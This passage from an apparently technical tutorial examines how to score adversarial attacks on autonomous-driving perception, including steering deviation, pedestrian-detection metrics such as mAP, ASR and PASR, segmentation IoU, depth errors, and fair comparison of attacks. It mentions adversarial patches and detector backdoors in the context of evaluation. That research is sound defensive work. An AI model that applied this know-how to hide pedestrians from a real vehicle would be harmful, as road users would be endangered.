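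Deviation from the clean prediction measures how sensitive a model is to an attack. Deviation from the correct answer measures how wrong the model is while under attack. Suppose a bend requires a steering angle of 10°, and the model outputs 4° without any attack:

| | Output | Deviation from clean prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4° | 0° | 6° |
| Attack E | 9° | 5° | 1° |
| Attack F | −1° | 5° | 11° |

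Both attacks change the steering angle by 5°, so they score the same when measured against the clean prediction. But attack E improves the car's steering.

The two measures limit each other. If f(x) is the clean prediction and y is the correct answer, then

$$|f(x+\delta) - y| \;\le\; |f(x) - y| + |f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$$

The error under attack is at most the clean error plus the deviation, which is 6° + 5° = 11° in the example. When the clean error is small, the choice of reference makes little difference.

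Researchers on optical flow, the estimated motion of each point between two frames, report both quality and robustness. *Detection Defenses* (2023) measures both with the average endpoint error, which is the mean length of the difference between two flow vectors over all pixels. It measures quality as the distance between the predicted flow and the true flow, and robustness as the distance between the clean and attacked predictions. For a patch attack, the robustness score covers only the pixels outside the patch, where the prediction should stay the same.

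If models were ranked on sensitivity alone, the model with K = 0 from the previous section would come first, although it ignores its input. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore rank optical flow methods on both quality and robustness. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested three steering networks on road images from Udacity, an online school that published driving data for a competition. On a scale from −1 to 1, the networks had root mean square errors between 0.091 and 0.106. A model that always outputs zero, which also ignores its input, would have an error of 0.207, only about twice as large.

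Using clean predictions as the reference can also miscount successes in object detection. If a detector mistakes a post for a pedestrian and the attack removes that box, the evaluator will record a success even though the output is now correct.

### Average steering deviation and fixed thresholds

The simplest way to score an attack on steering is to average the deviation it causes. Wu and colleagues averaged over 800 attacks and found deviations of 0.48 for their image-specific attack and 0.11 for their universal attack. At eight times the strength, these averages rose to 2.447 and 0.128. The universal attack barely improved because a stronger perturbation raised the steering output on some frames and lowered it on others.

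A deviation of 2.447 is larger than any real steering change, because two commands on the network's scale from −1 to 1 can differ by at most 2. An evaluator should clip each output to the range the vehicle can carry out before measuring the deviation.

Averages also hide how the deviation is spread over the frames:

| Attack | Deviation in four frames | Mean | Root mean square | Frames above 0.3 |
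|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |
| H | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% |

The two attacks have the same mean, but only H exceeds 0.3. Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering prediction more than 0.3 from the clean prediction. Four of their five attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images for all three networks. The fifth, a repeated form of FGSM, succeeded on 59% of images for the weakest network and 16% for the strongest.

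Deng and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing 0.3. The success rates of all five attacks began to fall at about that threshold, and a path drawn on a road image with a deviation of 0.3 clearly turned the wrong way. The first reason is weak, because several of the attacks search for an output that differs from the clean prediction by exactly the threshold. On one image, such an attack moved the steering from −0.042 to 0.267, a deviation of 0.309. Success rates may therefore fall above 0.3 because that was the attacks' target, regardless of how much deviation matters on the road.

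The second reason concerns driving, but the car's path depends on speed and on how long a steering error lasts. In a simple model of a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, an error of 1° at the front wheels, held for a second at 50 km/h, moves the car about 0.6 metres sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it stays in the lane. If the error lasts 1.2 seconds, the car crosses the line. The sideways shift grows with the square of both speed and duration, so at 100 km/h the same error brings the car to the line in about 0.6 seconds.

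A threshold from this calculation applies to one speed, one lane width and one duration, all of which the evaluator can state. A threshold on a normalised scale also needs a conversion to degrees. For example, 0.3 is 7.5° if a value of 1 stands for 25°, but 15° if it stands for 50°.

### Signed, absolute and path deviation

When an attack lasts for many frames, the evaluator has to combine the deviations into one score. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, compared three ways of doing this. They painted virtual black lines on roads in the CARLA driving simulator to make an end-to-end model crash. The first score added up the steering angles with their signs, so left and right cancelled. The second added up the absolute differences from the steering in an unattacked run. The third measured how far the car was,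 frame by frame, from its position in that run.

Take three invented attacks on a car that should drive straight ahead. In this simplified calculation, each steering change adds to the car's heading, and the heading then adds to its sideways displacement:

| Steering in four frames | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Sideways displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
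| +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the car swerves and straightens up again, possibly in the wrong lane, but the signed sum is zero. The absolute sum captures the swerve, but it is the same for the wobble in the third row and the steady turn in the first.

Boloor and colleagues let an automatic search look for the most damaging lines under each score. The table gives the share of 600 simulated runs that ended in each kind of failure:

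| Score guiding the search | Left turn: wrong lane | Straight: wrong lane | Right turn: wrong lane | Right turn: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 81.8% | 1.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Absolute difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

The absolute difference found the most failures in every column. Boloor and colleagues say the signed sum did poorly on the straight road because the model could recover: the car steered one way and then back, so the sum cancelled. On the left turn, a successful attack also made the car speed up, which steering scores don't measure. Neither explanation applies to the right turn, where the signed sum separated a successful attack from an unsuccessful one but still led to few collisions.

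Path deviation compares positions at the same moment, so a car that follows the correct path slightly faster than before will score as if it had left the path. Measuring only the sideways distance avoids this.

Signed deviation is still the right choice when the attacker is aiming for a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues count steering error as positive in the attacker's intended direction and negative in the opposite one. Several of the attacks they compared sometimes pushed one model in the unintended direction, which an absolute score would have counted as success.

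Two simulated drives can also differ without any attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which studies driving models that reason in words before they act, therefore measures *excess deviation*, the deviation under attack minus the deviation in an unattacked run. If unattacked runs deviate by 0.4 metres and attacked runs by 0.5, the attack accounts for 0.1 metres.

### How mAP and ASR treat a badly drawn box

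Object detectors need a rule for deciding when a predicted box matches a real object. The usual one is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. A prediction normally counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

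*Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector found. To compute *average precision*, the evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident and recalculates both values, adding one box at a time. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean over all classes, so it equals average precision when pedestrians are the only class.

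For the attack success rate, Cao and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{objects correctly detected under attack}}{\text{all reference objects}}$$

Now suppose that a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 120 high, or 4,800 pixels in all. Before the attack, the detector draws this box exactly. Under attack it draws two smaller boxes inside it, one over the head and chest and the other over the legs:

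| Predicted box | Size | IoU with the pedestrian | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and chest | 40 × 50 pixels | 2,000 / 4,800 = 0.42 | No |
| Legs | 40 × 55 pixels | 2,200 / 4,800 = 0.46 | No |

Neither box reaches 0.5. Precision is 0 out of 2 and recall is 0 out of 1, so mAP falls from 100% to 0 and ASR is 100%. The attack is a complete success by both measures, although the detector still marks seven eighths of the pedestrian. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would slow down or stop for such boxes.

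That is likely if the planner treats any box in its lane as an obstacle. It is less certain if the system estimates distance from the height of the box. For a person 1.7 metres tall and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the full box gives a distance of 14 metres, but the box over the head and chest gives 34 metres, so a car using the second estimate would brake later.

False boxes can also lower mAP without hiding any pedestrians. Suppose a detector finds both pedestrians in a frame but also mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian, with more confidence than it has in either real one. Taking the three detections in order of confidence, precision is 0, then 1/2, then 2/3, while recall is 0, then 1/2, then 1. Cao and colleagues' formula gives an mAP of ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 58%, although ASR is zero.

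*BadDet+* (2026) reports such cases for *backdoor* attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a later trigger makes objects vanish. An older attack, UBA, reduced the mAP of two detectors to below 5%, but only 44% of the objects disappeared for one detector and 29% for the other. On a third detector, mAP was 0.2% and 98% of the objects disappeared. Judged by mAP alone, all three attacks would seem almost completely successful.

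*Fluently Lying* (2026) measures the gap by subtracting the percentage of detections removed from the percentage of mAP lost. In one test with ε = 8, the difference was 63 percentage points. The detector still produced many boxes but had lost most of its accuracy.

mAP can also make an attack look weaker than it is. *Fluently Lying* follows the common practice of including boxes with confidences down to 0.001 in mAP, but it counts a detection only from 0.25 upwards. If an attack lowers the confidence of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.1 and adds no false ones, the order of the boxes stays the same and so does mAP. A system with a cut-off at 0.25 would then see no pedestrians at all.

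Guo and colleagues list the fall in mAP, the disappearance rate and the increase in false detections as separate measures, and evaluators have good reason to report all three. Many papers still use mAP as their main measure, including *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) in its digital tests.

Changing the IoU threshold shows whether a model more often draws inaccurate boxes or omits them. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, from 20.1% to 95.6%, because the model nearly always drew a box but seldom an accurate one. The rate changed little for models that tended to omit the box, since a missing box counts as a failure at every threshold.

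### The practical attack success rate

To exclude badly drawn boxes, Cao and colleagues proposed the *practical attack success rate* (PASR) in August 2025. A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the reference box at all. An image counts as a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden:

$$\mathrm{PASR} = \frac{\text{images with at least one hidden pedestrian}}{\text{images in which the detector found a pedestrian before the attack}}$$

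The pedestrian with two poor boxes is not hidden, so PASR is 0.

The table shows results for patches that attackers trained on one detector, YOLOv2, and tested on two others. T-SEA is an earlier patch attack and P³A is the one that Cao and colleagues developed. All values are percentages, averaged over eight datasets:

| Patch | YOLOv3: mAP | ASR | PASR | Faster R-CNN: mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
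| Random pattern | 87.61 | 12.09 | 16.99 | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| T-SEA | 32.22 | 52.28 | 36.16 | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| P³A | 16.45 | 67.40 | 50.24 | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

On YOLOv3, the T-SEA patch reduced mAP to 32.22%, and 52.28% of pedestrians no longer had a correct box. In 36.16% of images, at least one pedestrian had no box at all. The random pattern had the same effect in 16.99% of images, so only about 19 of the 36 percentage points come from the patch's design.

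On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA raised ASR by 15 points over the random pattern but PASR by only 3. Most of its apparent success therefore came from poor boxes, which supports the case against mAP and ASR. The choice of score can also change which attack ranks higher. With patches trained on YOLOv5 and tested on INRIA, a set of everyday photographs of people, P³A beat T-SEA on mAP (34% against 56%, where lower is better) and on ASR (49% against 41%), but lost on PASR (22% against 28%).

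PASR has problems of its own, beginning with the fact that it counts images. Suppose an attack hides each pedestrian with a probability of 50%, independently of the others:

| Pedestrians in the image | Share of pedestrians hidden | Images with at least one hidden | Images with all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The third column shows PASR, which rises as the crowd grows even though the attack is no better. The last column uses the rule in *DETOUR* (2026), which counts an attack on one class as successful only if the detector misses every object of that class. For five pedestrians, PASR is 97%, while the success rate under the *DETOUR* rule is 3%.

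Because PASR counts images rather than pedestrians, it can also exceed ASR, even though its condition for each pedestrian is stricter. For example, if the detector finds the only pedestrian in one image and completely misses one of four in another, ASR is 1 in 5 and PASR is 1 in 2. On KITTI street scenes, a T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv5 had a PASR of 29.48% and an ASR of 27.09%.

Crowds can also lower PASR. Cao and colleagues do not count a pedestrian as hidden if any predicted box overlaps the reference box, even if the predicted box belongs to someone nearby. If the detector missed a child completely but an adult's box covered the child's shoulder, the child would count as detected.

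PASR also ignores distance, so a pedestrian on the pavement 80 metres away counts as much as one in front of the bumper. Cao and colleagues defend the strict rule by citing safety regulations, such as the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which requires a vehicle to pass every mandated test. But those tests check whether a vehicle responds to a particular pedestrian, not whether it detects everyone in view, so they support testing the vehicle more than they support using PASR.

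Some newer scores take danger into account. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines zones where an object matters for a collision and penalises missed objects there. In one comparison of four sets of results, the set with the highest safety score (0.58) had an mAP of 0.22, while the set with the highest mAP (0.37) had a safety score of 0.47. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, because a lane error can change which objects are in the way. Both papers caution that their scores cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

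### Small objects in segmentation

The simplest score for segmentation is *pixel accuracy*, the share of pixels assigned the right class, but large areas such as road and sky dominate it. The usual alternative is mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures how much the predicted and true areas of each class overlap. The *class-wise* version adds up the intersections and unions for a class over all images before dividing, whereas the *image-wise* version computes the IoU in each image and averages the results.

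Consider two frames of a million pixels each. In one, a nearby pedestrian covers 10,000 pixels, and the model labels all of them correctly. In the other, a distant pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and the attack erases them:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 1,999,900 / 2,000,000 | 99.995% |
| Class-wise IoU for pedestrians | 10,000 / 10,100 | 99% |
| Image-wise IoU for pedestrians | (100% + 0%) / 2 | 50% |

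Only the image-wise score reveals that one of the two pedestrians has vanished.

In 2024, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found a similar pattern in a model that its developers had trained to resist attacks. The test used the PASCAL VOC photographs and an L∞ budget of 8/255. For each image and score, they kept the most damaging of ten attacks:

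| Score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 93.1% | 70.6% |
| Class-wise mean IoU | 73.5% | 32.7% |
| Image-wise mean IoU | 75.1% | 12.9% |

The model kept three quarters of its performance when measured by pixel accuracy, but about a sixth when measured by image-wise mean IoU. In one pair of example pictures, the attack deleted the small birds completely but left much of a large one. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in this dataset, and excluding it lowered pixel accuracy under attack to 55.5%.

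This gap did not appear in their results for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. For the models with any real robustness, the image-wise score under attack was slightly higher than the class-wise score. The Cityscapes results came from different models, so the dataset may not be the only reason. Halmosi and colleagues note that the image-wise score is most useful when images contain only a few objects.

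Street scenes often contain many pedestrians. If both pedestrians in the example stood in the same frame, the image-wise IoU would also be 99%, and the score would again not reflect the loss of the distant one. Counting objects is therefore better for driving, for example by recording a pedestrian as lost when the model labels less than half of their pixels correctly. Grouping the results by distance then distinguishes a pedestrian missed at 10 metres from one missed at 100.

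### Depth errors

Attacks on depth estimation, like those on steering, need a threshold for success. *SwitchPatch* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the error is at least 14% of the true depth, which is 1.4 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 8.4 metres at 60. If a vehicle plans to stop 5 metres behind another, only the larger error would exceed that gap. The direction of the error also matters, because an overestimate delays braking and an underestimate causes needless braking.

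An attack can also make an object blend into its background. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes attacks on stereo systems, which estimate depth from the difference between two cameras' views. Its *hiding error* is the share of the object's pixels whose estimated depth still differs clearly from the background's, so a lower value means a more successful attack. A second score is the share of the object's pixels whose estimated depth differs from the prediction without the attack. As written, the formula for this score sets no minimum difference, so it would count a change of one millimetre.

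### Choices to fix before the attack

An evaluator who chooses the success condition after seeing the results can pick whichever version suits the conclusion. Writing it down beforehand prevents this. Two invented tests might use these conditions:

| Choice | Steering at 50 km/h | Pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Recorded human steering, with the clean prediction reported as well | Hand-drawn boxes |
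| Threshold | 1° at the front wheels in the attacker's direction, lasting 1.2 seconds | No box with an IoU of 0.1 or more and a confidence of at least 0.25 |
| Unit counted | One approach to a bend | One pedestrian within 40 metres |
| Excluded | Approaches on which the unattacked model already exceeds the threshold | Pedestrians whom the detector misses without the attack |

The unit also has to include how many attempts the attacker gets. For recorded data, *ReasonBreak* counts a success if any of several queries works. Under that rule, an attack that works on 5% of attempts would succeed in 64% of cases with 20 independent attempts.

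For a patch, the unit should include the viewing positions. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) placed patches in digital reconstructions of real scenes and viewed them from many angles and distances. Patches that worked from the position they were designed for often failed from others. Comparison with photographs of printed patches showed that pasting a patch onto flat images could predict high success from close, oblique positions where the real patch almost never worked.

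Excluding cases that were already wrong changes the result considerably. Suppose a scene set contains 100 pedestrians, of whom a detector finds 80 without an attack. Under attack, it loses 32 of those 80 but happens to find 5 of the other 20:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians missed under attack | (32 + 15) / 100 | 47% |
| Increase in misses | 47% − 20% | 27 points |
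| Detected pedestrians that the attack removed | 32 / 80 | 40% |

The last score isolates the attack's effect best. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) uses it for vehicles that share sensor data. Every attack it tested removed at least 80% of the objects that only the other vehicle could see. The attacks differed mainly on objects that both vehicles could see, so pooling the two groups would have made the attacks harder to compare.

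When testing patches, the evaluator can also exclude cases in which a plain grey patch already makes the model fail, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* does with its control set.

However, excluding the pedestrians that a detector misses without an attack can make a poor detector look robust. Suppose one detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians and loses 30 of them under attack, while another finds only the 60 easiest and loses 12. The attack success rates are 32% and 20%, so the second detector looks more robust, even though it misses 52 pedestrians under attack and the first misses 35. To compare the two detectors' robustness, the evaluator should use only the pedestrians that both find without an attack, and also report each detector's total number of misses.

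## Running attacks so that the comparison is fair

An attack that meets the success condition proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but a failed attack may simply have missed one. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of frames that are vulnerable. It can be far below that share if the search stopped early, optimized a loss that does not match the success condition, or followed gradients that carry no information.

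### Checking an attack that fails

The easiest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the damage grows. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the segmentation model Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than its rivals after 20 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In a second test, with 40 steps and a budget of only 2/255, its mean IoU was 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer. A smaller budget cannot make an attack stronger, so the extra steps probably explain the different result.

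Extra steps should never reduce an attack's damage, as long as the software keeps the best perturbation found so far. But in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that an attack called EBAD lowered the mAP of the detector Faster R-CNN by 24.3% with one query and by only 22.4% with ten. They suspect this happened because EBAD's search method, borrowed from image classification, optimizes for something other than lowering mAP.

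The next check is to restart the search from random points within the perturbation budget. If the restarts end with very different amounts of damage, one start is not enough. However, restarts use computing time, so they can weaken an attack that has a fixed allowance of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A score of 100% meant that an attack always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. In one test, the original APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The toolbox version restarted the search five times by default instead of once, and used up its allowance before it could try smaller perturbation budgets.

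Trying several losses can reveal a search that has stalled. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends on the probability of the correct class. If that class's raw score is 20 points above its only rival's, the gradient shrinks to about two billionths of its maximum, and rounding errors can distort its direction. A loss based on the difference between the raw scores avoids this. On ImageNet photographs with an L∞ limit, Cinà and colleagues measured 39.1% for the original APGD, which used cross-entropy, and 97% for a version that used a score-difference loss.

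Sometimes changing the loss does not help because part of the system blocks the gradient. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. Yet a change of 9 grey levels can alter any pixel's rounded value. The evaluator can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or use an attack that does not need gradients.

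A typical sign of uninformative gradients is that a perturbation computed on another model does as much damage as one computed on the target. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked the detector DeTR with full access, its mAP fell by 8.0%. Perturbations computed on another detector, RetinaNet, lowered it by 8.8%. The difference is small and could be chance, since the test used 500 images. But an attacker with full access to DeTR could use either perturbation, so the 8.0% drop is poor evidence that DeTR is robust.

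An attack's success rate should also approach 100% as the budget grows. With an L∞ budget of 255 grey levels, the attacker can replace a frame with any other picture, which no model can withstand. One implementation tested by Cinà and colleagues succeeded on only 43% of images with an unlimited budget, which suggests that it is faulty. A weak attack can still pass this check. The toolbox's APGD eventually succeeded on 98.8% of images, but needed much larger perturbations than the original implementation.

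The last check is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size, applied to the same area and given the same number of tries. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried to make a YOLO detector report objects that were not there, while keeping the LPIPS distance at or below 0.05. Noise over the whole image succeeded in 0.6% of cases, noise in a band around the edge of the detected object in 23.1%, and one of their attacks in 49.8%. Well-placed noise alone therefore achieved almost half of that attack's success rate.

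### Ten attacks on segmentation models

Training an image classifier to withstand attacks usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. Several published segmentation models were reportedly robust but still about as accurate as ordinary models. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that earlier evaluators had used weak attacks.

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 models whose developers had used *adversarial training*, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct answers. For twelve of the models, half the images in each training batch were attacked, and for the other ten, all of them were. Six of the ten attacks in the study were designed to do the most damage within the budget of 8/255, using different losses and 200 or 300 steps. The other four were designed to find the smallest perturbation that would change nearly all the pixel labels, and if that perturbation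 exceeded the budget, they scaled it down.

All twelve models trained on batches in which half the images were attacked fell to about zero on pixel accuracy and both versions of mean IoU. One of the training methods, DDC-AT, had looked effective in an earlier result quoted by *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, where a model kept a mean IoU of 23% after ten steps of the CosPGD attack. Halmosi and colleagues measured 0.00% for the same model design and training method. They processed the images differently, but reproduced the published values when they copied the original procedure.

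The table gives image-wise mean IoU on Cityscapes street scenes for three models of the same design. DDC-AT used half-attacked batches, and the other two used only attacked images:

| Attack | DDC-AT | PGD-AT-100 | SegPGD-AT-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| DAG, step size 0.001 | 45.3% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| DAG, step size 0.003 | 20.8% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| PAdam-CE | 1.1% | 20.7% | 23.1% |
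| SEA-JSD | 0.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Worst of all ten for each image | 0.02% | 15.9% | 21.8% |

An evaluator who ran only DAG with the smaller step would have ranked DDC-AT first by a wide margin, but DDC-AT ranks last under the full set of attacks. DAG even raised the other two models' scores slightly above their scores on the original images.

No single attack could replace the set. SEA-JSD did the most damage to PGD-AT-100, while PAdam-CE did the most to SegPGD-AT-100. On a second SegPGD-AT-100 model with a different design, PAdam-CE was the best attack for 67% of the Cityscapes images. On a model from the team that developed the SEA attacks, tested on PASCAL VOC photographs, PAdam-CE was best for only 8% of images, and SEA-JSD led with 42%.

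The models trained entirely on attacked images retained some robustness, but the two in the table had much lower accuracy on clean images. Their scores under attack, 15.9% and 21.8%, are still upper bounds, since an eleventh attack might lower them further.

### SemSegBench and DetecBench

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers many more models with fewer attacks. It reports 6,139 evaluations across 137 models, including tests with blur, noise and simulated weather. It tests the segmentation models with PGD and two variants designed for segmentation, SegPGD and CosPGD, and the detectors with PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start. The main L∞ test uses a budget of 8/255, a step size of 0.01 (about 2.6 grey levels) and 20 steps. Each model's score is its worst result across the attacks.

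Nearly all the segmentation models failed completely in that test, so it cannot rank them. A difference between scores of 0.1% and 0.3% is little evidence of which model would fail first as the budget grew. A budget of 2/255 did separate Mask2Former from SegFormer. The detectors kept enough precision to be compared, and some with large image-processing networks, such as DINO and GLIP, did well. A detector's precision on clean images predicted its performance under blur, noise and weather much better than its robustness to attacks, which it predicted poorly.

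A test at a single budget can rank models at that budget if their scores are well spread and the attacks suit all of them equally. It cannot show which model is better at another budget, as the crossing curves of LipSSD and SLipSSD showed. The attacks did not suit all the segmentation models equally. Mask2Former's software does not provide the per-pixel loss that SegPGD and CosPGD need, so the model was tested only with PGD. According to the main text, Mask2Former is more robust than the larger InternImage models, but according to an appendix, it is merely harder to attack.

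For detectors, the benchmark used general-purpose attacks because they work on every design. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* justifies this choice by arguing that only the models' relative performance matters. But a weak attack can reverse a ranking, as DAG did with DDC-AT. The detectors' scores levelled off after about ten steps, which suggests these attacks had converged, but an attack designed for detectors might still do more damage.

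### Equal budgets, queries and access

A fair comparison of attacks needs the same clean baseline, as well as equal budgets, access and computing allowances. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software libraries supply different trained weights for the same detector and sometimes update them. They therefore took all their weights from one release of one library and reported the percentage by which mAP fell.

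The computing allowance can decide which attack wins. On Faster R-CNN, Nguyen and colleagues measured these falls in mAP:

| Attack | One query | Ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 16.9% | 55.6% |
| EBAD, computed on the same detector | 24.3% | 22.4% |
| DPatch | 4.8% | 6.4% |

EBAD performs best with one query and TOG with ten. DPatch, a patch attack, normally takes between 1,000 and 20,000 steps, so a ten-step test is a poor measure of what it can do. Nguyen and colleagues limited the number of queries because a defender might notice repeated ones. The limit makes sense for an outsider who sends images to someone else's system, but not for an attacker who has a copy of the model and can run it as often as they like.

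Attacks that make the same number of queries can also differ in computing time. With ten queries each, TOG took 3.9 seconds per image and CAT, an attack that uses two detectors, took 28.6 seconds. Comparing attacks by their number of steps can mislead too, because one step may need several passes through the network. Cinà and colleagues therefore count every forward pass, which computes an output, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient.

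Navaratnarajah and colleagues list size, queries and success together. The table shows their attempts to add a false detection, using attacks that could see the detector's confidence scores. PRFA is the rectangle attack described earlier. Some versions changed only "important" pixels, a small set that is enough on its own to produce the original detection. Finding this set took about 2,125 extra queries per image, which the original query counts leave out. BlackCAtt, their own attack, also starts from such a set, so the last column adds the same cost to it:

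| Attack | Values changed | RMS change (grey levels) | Success | Queries listed | Queries with pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 98.9% | 3.9 | 79.2% | 107 | 107 |
| Square Attack, important pixels | 5.1% | 3.4 | 70.4% | 23 | 2,148 |
| PRFA | 98.9% | 4.0 | 55.6% | 76 | 76 |
| PRFA, important pixels | 4.5% | 0.7 | 56.4% | 62 | 2,187 |
| BlackCAtt | 0.7% | 1.1 | 68.3% | 42 | 2,167 |
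| Sparse-RS | 0.5% | 10.3 | 88.2% | 104 | 104 |

Square Attack restricted to important pixels needs less than a quarter as many queries as the unrestricted attack if only the listed queries are counted, but 20 times as many if the pixel search is included. An attacker can reuse the search for other goals on the same image, but even spread over three goals, it takes more than 700 queries per goal. In return, the attacker gets a perturbation that covers far less of the image.

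Sparse-RS has the highest success rate, but under a different limit. It can change at most 0.5% of the values, with no limit on the RMS change, whereas the other attacks in the table are limited to an RMS change of 4 grey levels.

The query averages also seem to leave out failures. Each attack could run for up to 3,500 steps, and Square Attack failed on 20.8% of images. If each failure used 3,500 queries, the failures alone would bring the average over all images to at least 728, but the listed figure is 107. Averaging only over successes favours attacks that succeed only on easy images, so a report should also give the average over all attempts.

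### AttackBench: scoring the whole curve

Even when every attack is allowed the same number of passes, the choice of perturbation budget can decide which attack looks stronger. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by comparing attacks on accuracy across the whole range of budgets. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers and allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image. Their software records the smallest successful perturbation found during each attack, since many implementations return only the last one.

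They then combine all the attacks into a reference by taking the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. An attack's *optimality* on one model is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference has fooled the model on every image. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. An attack that matches the reference scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over the models.

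The same calculation works for steering. The five frames in the earlier robustness–perturbation curve needed 1, 3, 3, 6 and 12 grey levels, and these values serve as the reference. Another attack needs 2, 3, 6 and 6 grey levels for the first four frames and fails on the fifth. At a budget of 8, both attacks succeed on four frames and look equally strong. Over the whole curve, ε₀ is 12, the reference area is 5 and the other attack's area is 5.8, so its optimality is (12 − 5.8) / (12 − 5), or 89%.

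One very robust frame can hide such differences. If the fifth frame needed 100 grey levels instead of 12, the same attack would score 99%, even with unchanged results on the other four frames. Cinà and colleagues intend the score to penalise attacks less on robust models, but an evaluator should still look at the curves. The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool, so adding a stronger one can lower the others' scores.

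None of the tested attacks reached 100%, which supports combining several, as Halmosi and colleagues did. FGSM scored 63% in the L∞ test on small photographs, compared with 98% for the best version of APGD.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), recommends using the rankings to choose an attack before testing a model, and presents an online leaderboard for this. The rankings come from tests on image classifiers, so they are only a starting point for a lane detector or a depth model.

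### Models the attacker has not seen

To measure how well attacks transfer, Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on every pairing of seven detectors, 49 in all. In each pairing, they computed the perturbation on a *surrogate* model and tested it on the target. The table gives the fall in mAP for three of the targets:

| Target | Perturbation computed on the target | Average for the six other detectors |
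|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone | 43.4% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| DeTR | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The YOLOv3 model was the most vulnerable of the seven to an attacker with full access and the least vulnerable to transferred attacks. Resisting transferred attacks therefore does not show that a model is robust, since an attacker may later obtain a copy of it or a better surrogate.

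Transfer also depends on direction. Perturbations computed on this YOLOv3 model lowered DeTR's mAP by 8.2%, but perturbations computed on DeTR lowered YOLOv3's by only 3.4%. An evaluator should name the surrogate for every result and try several. In a larger test on 26 detectors, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks computed on four surrogates transferred better than attacks computed on two. Newer detectors such as RTMDet and Grounding DINO lost less than 10% of their mAP. The evaluator should also mark any target that served as a surrogate, because the attacker has already seen it.

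### When the code is missing

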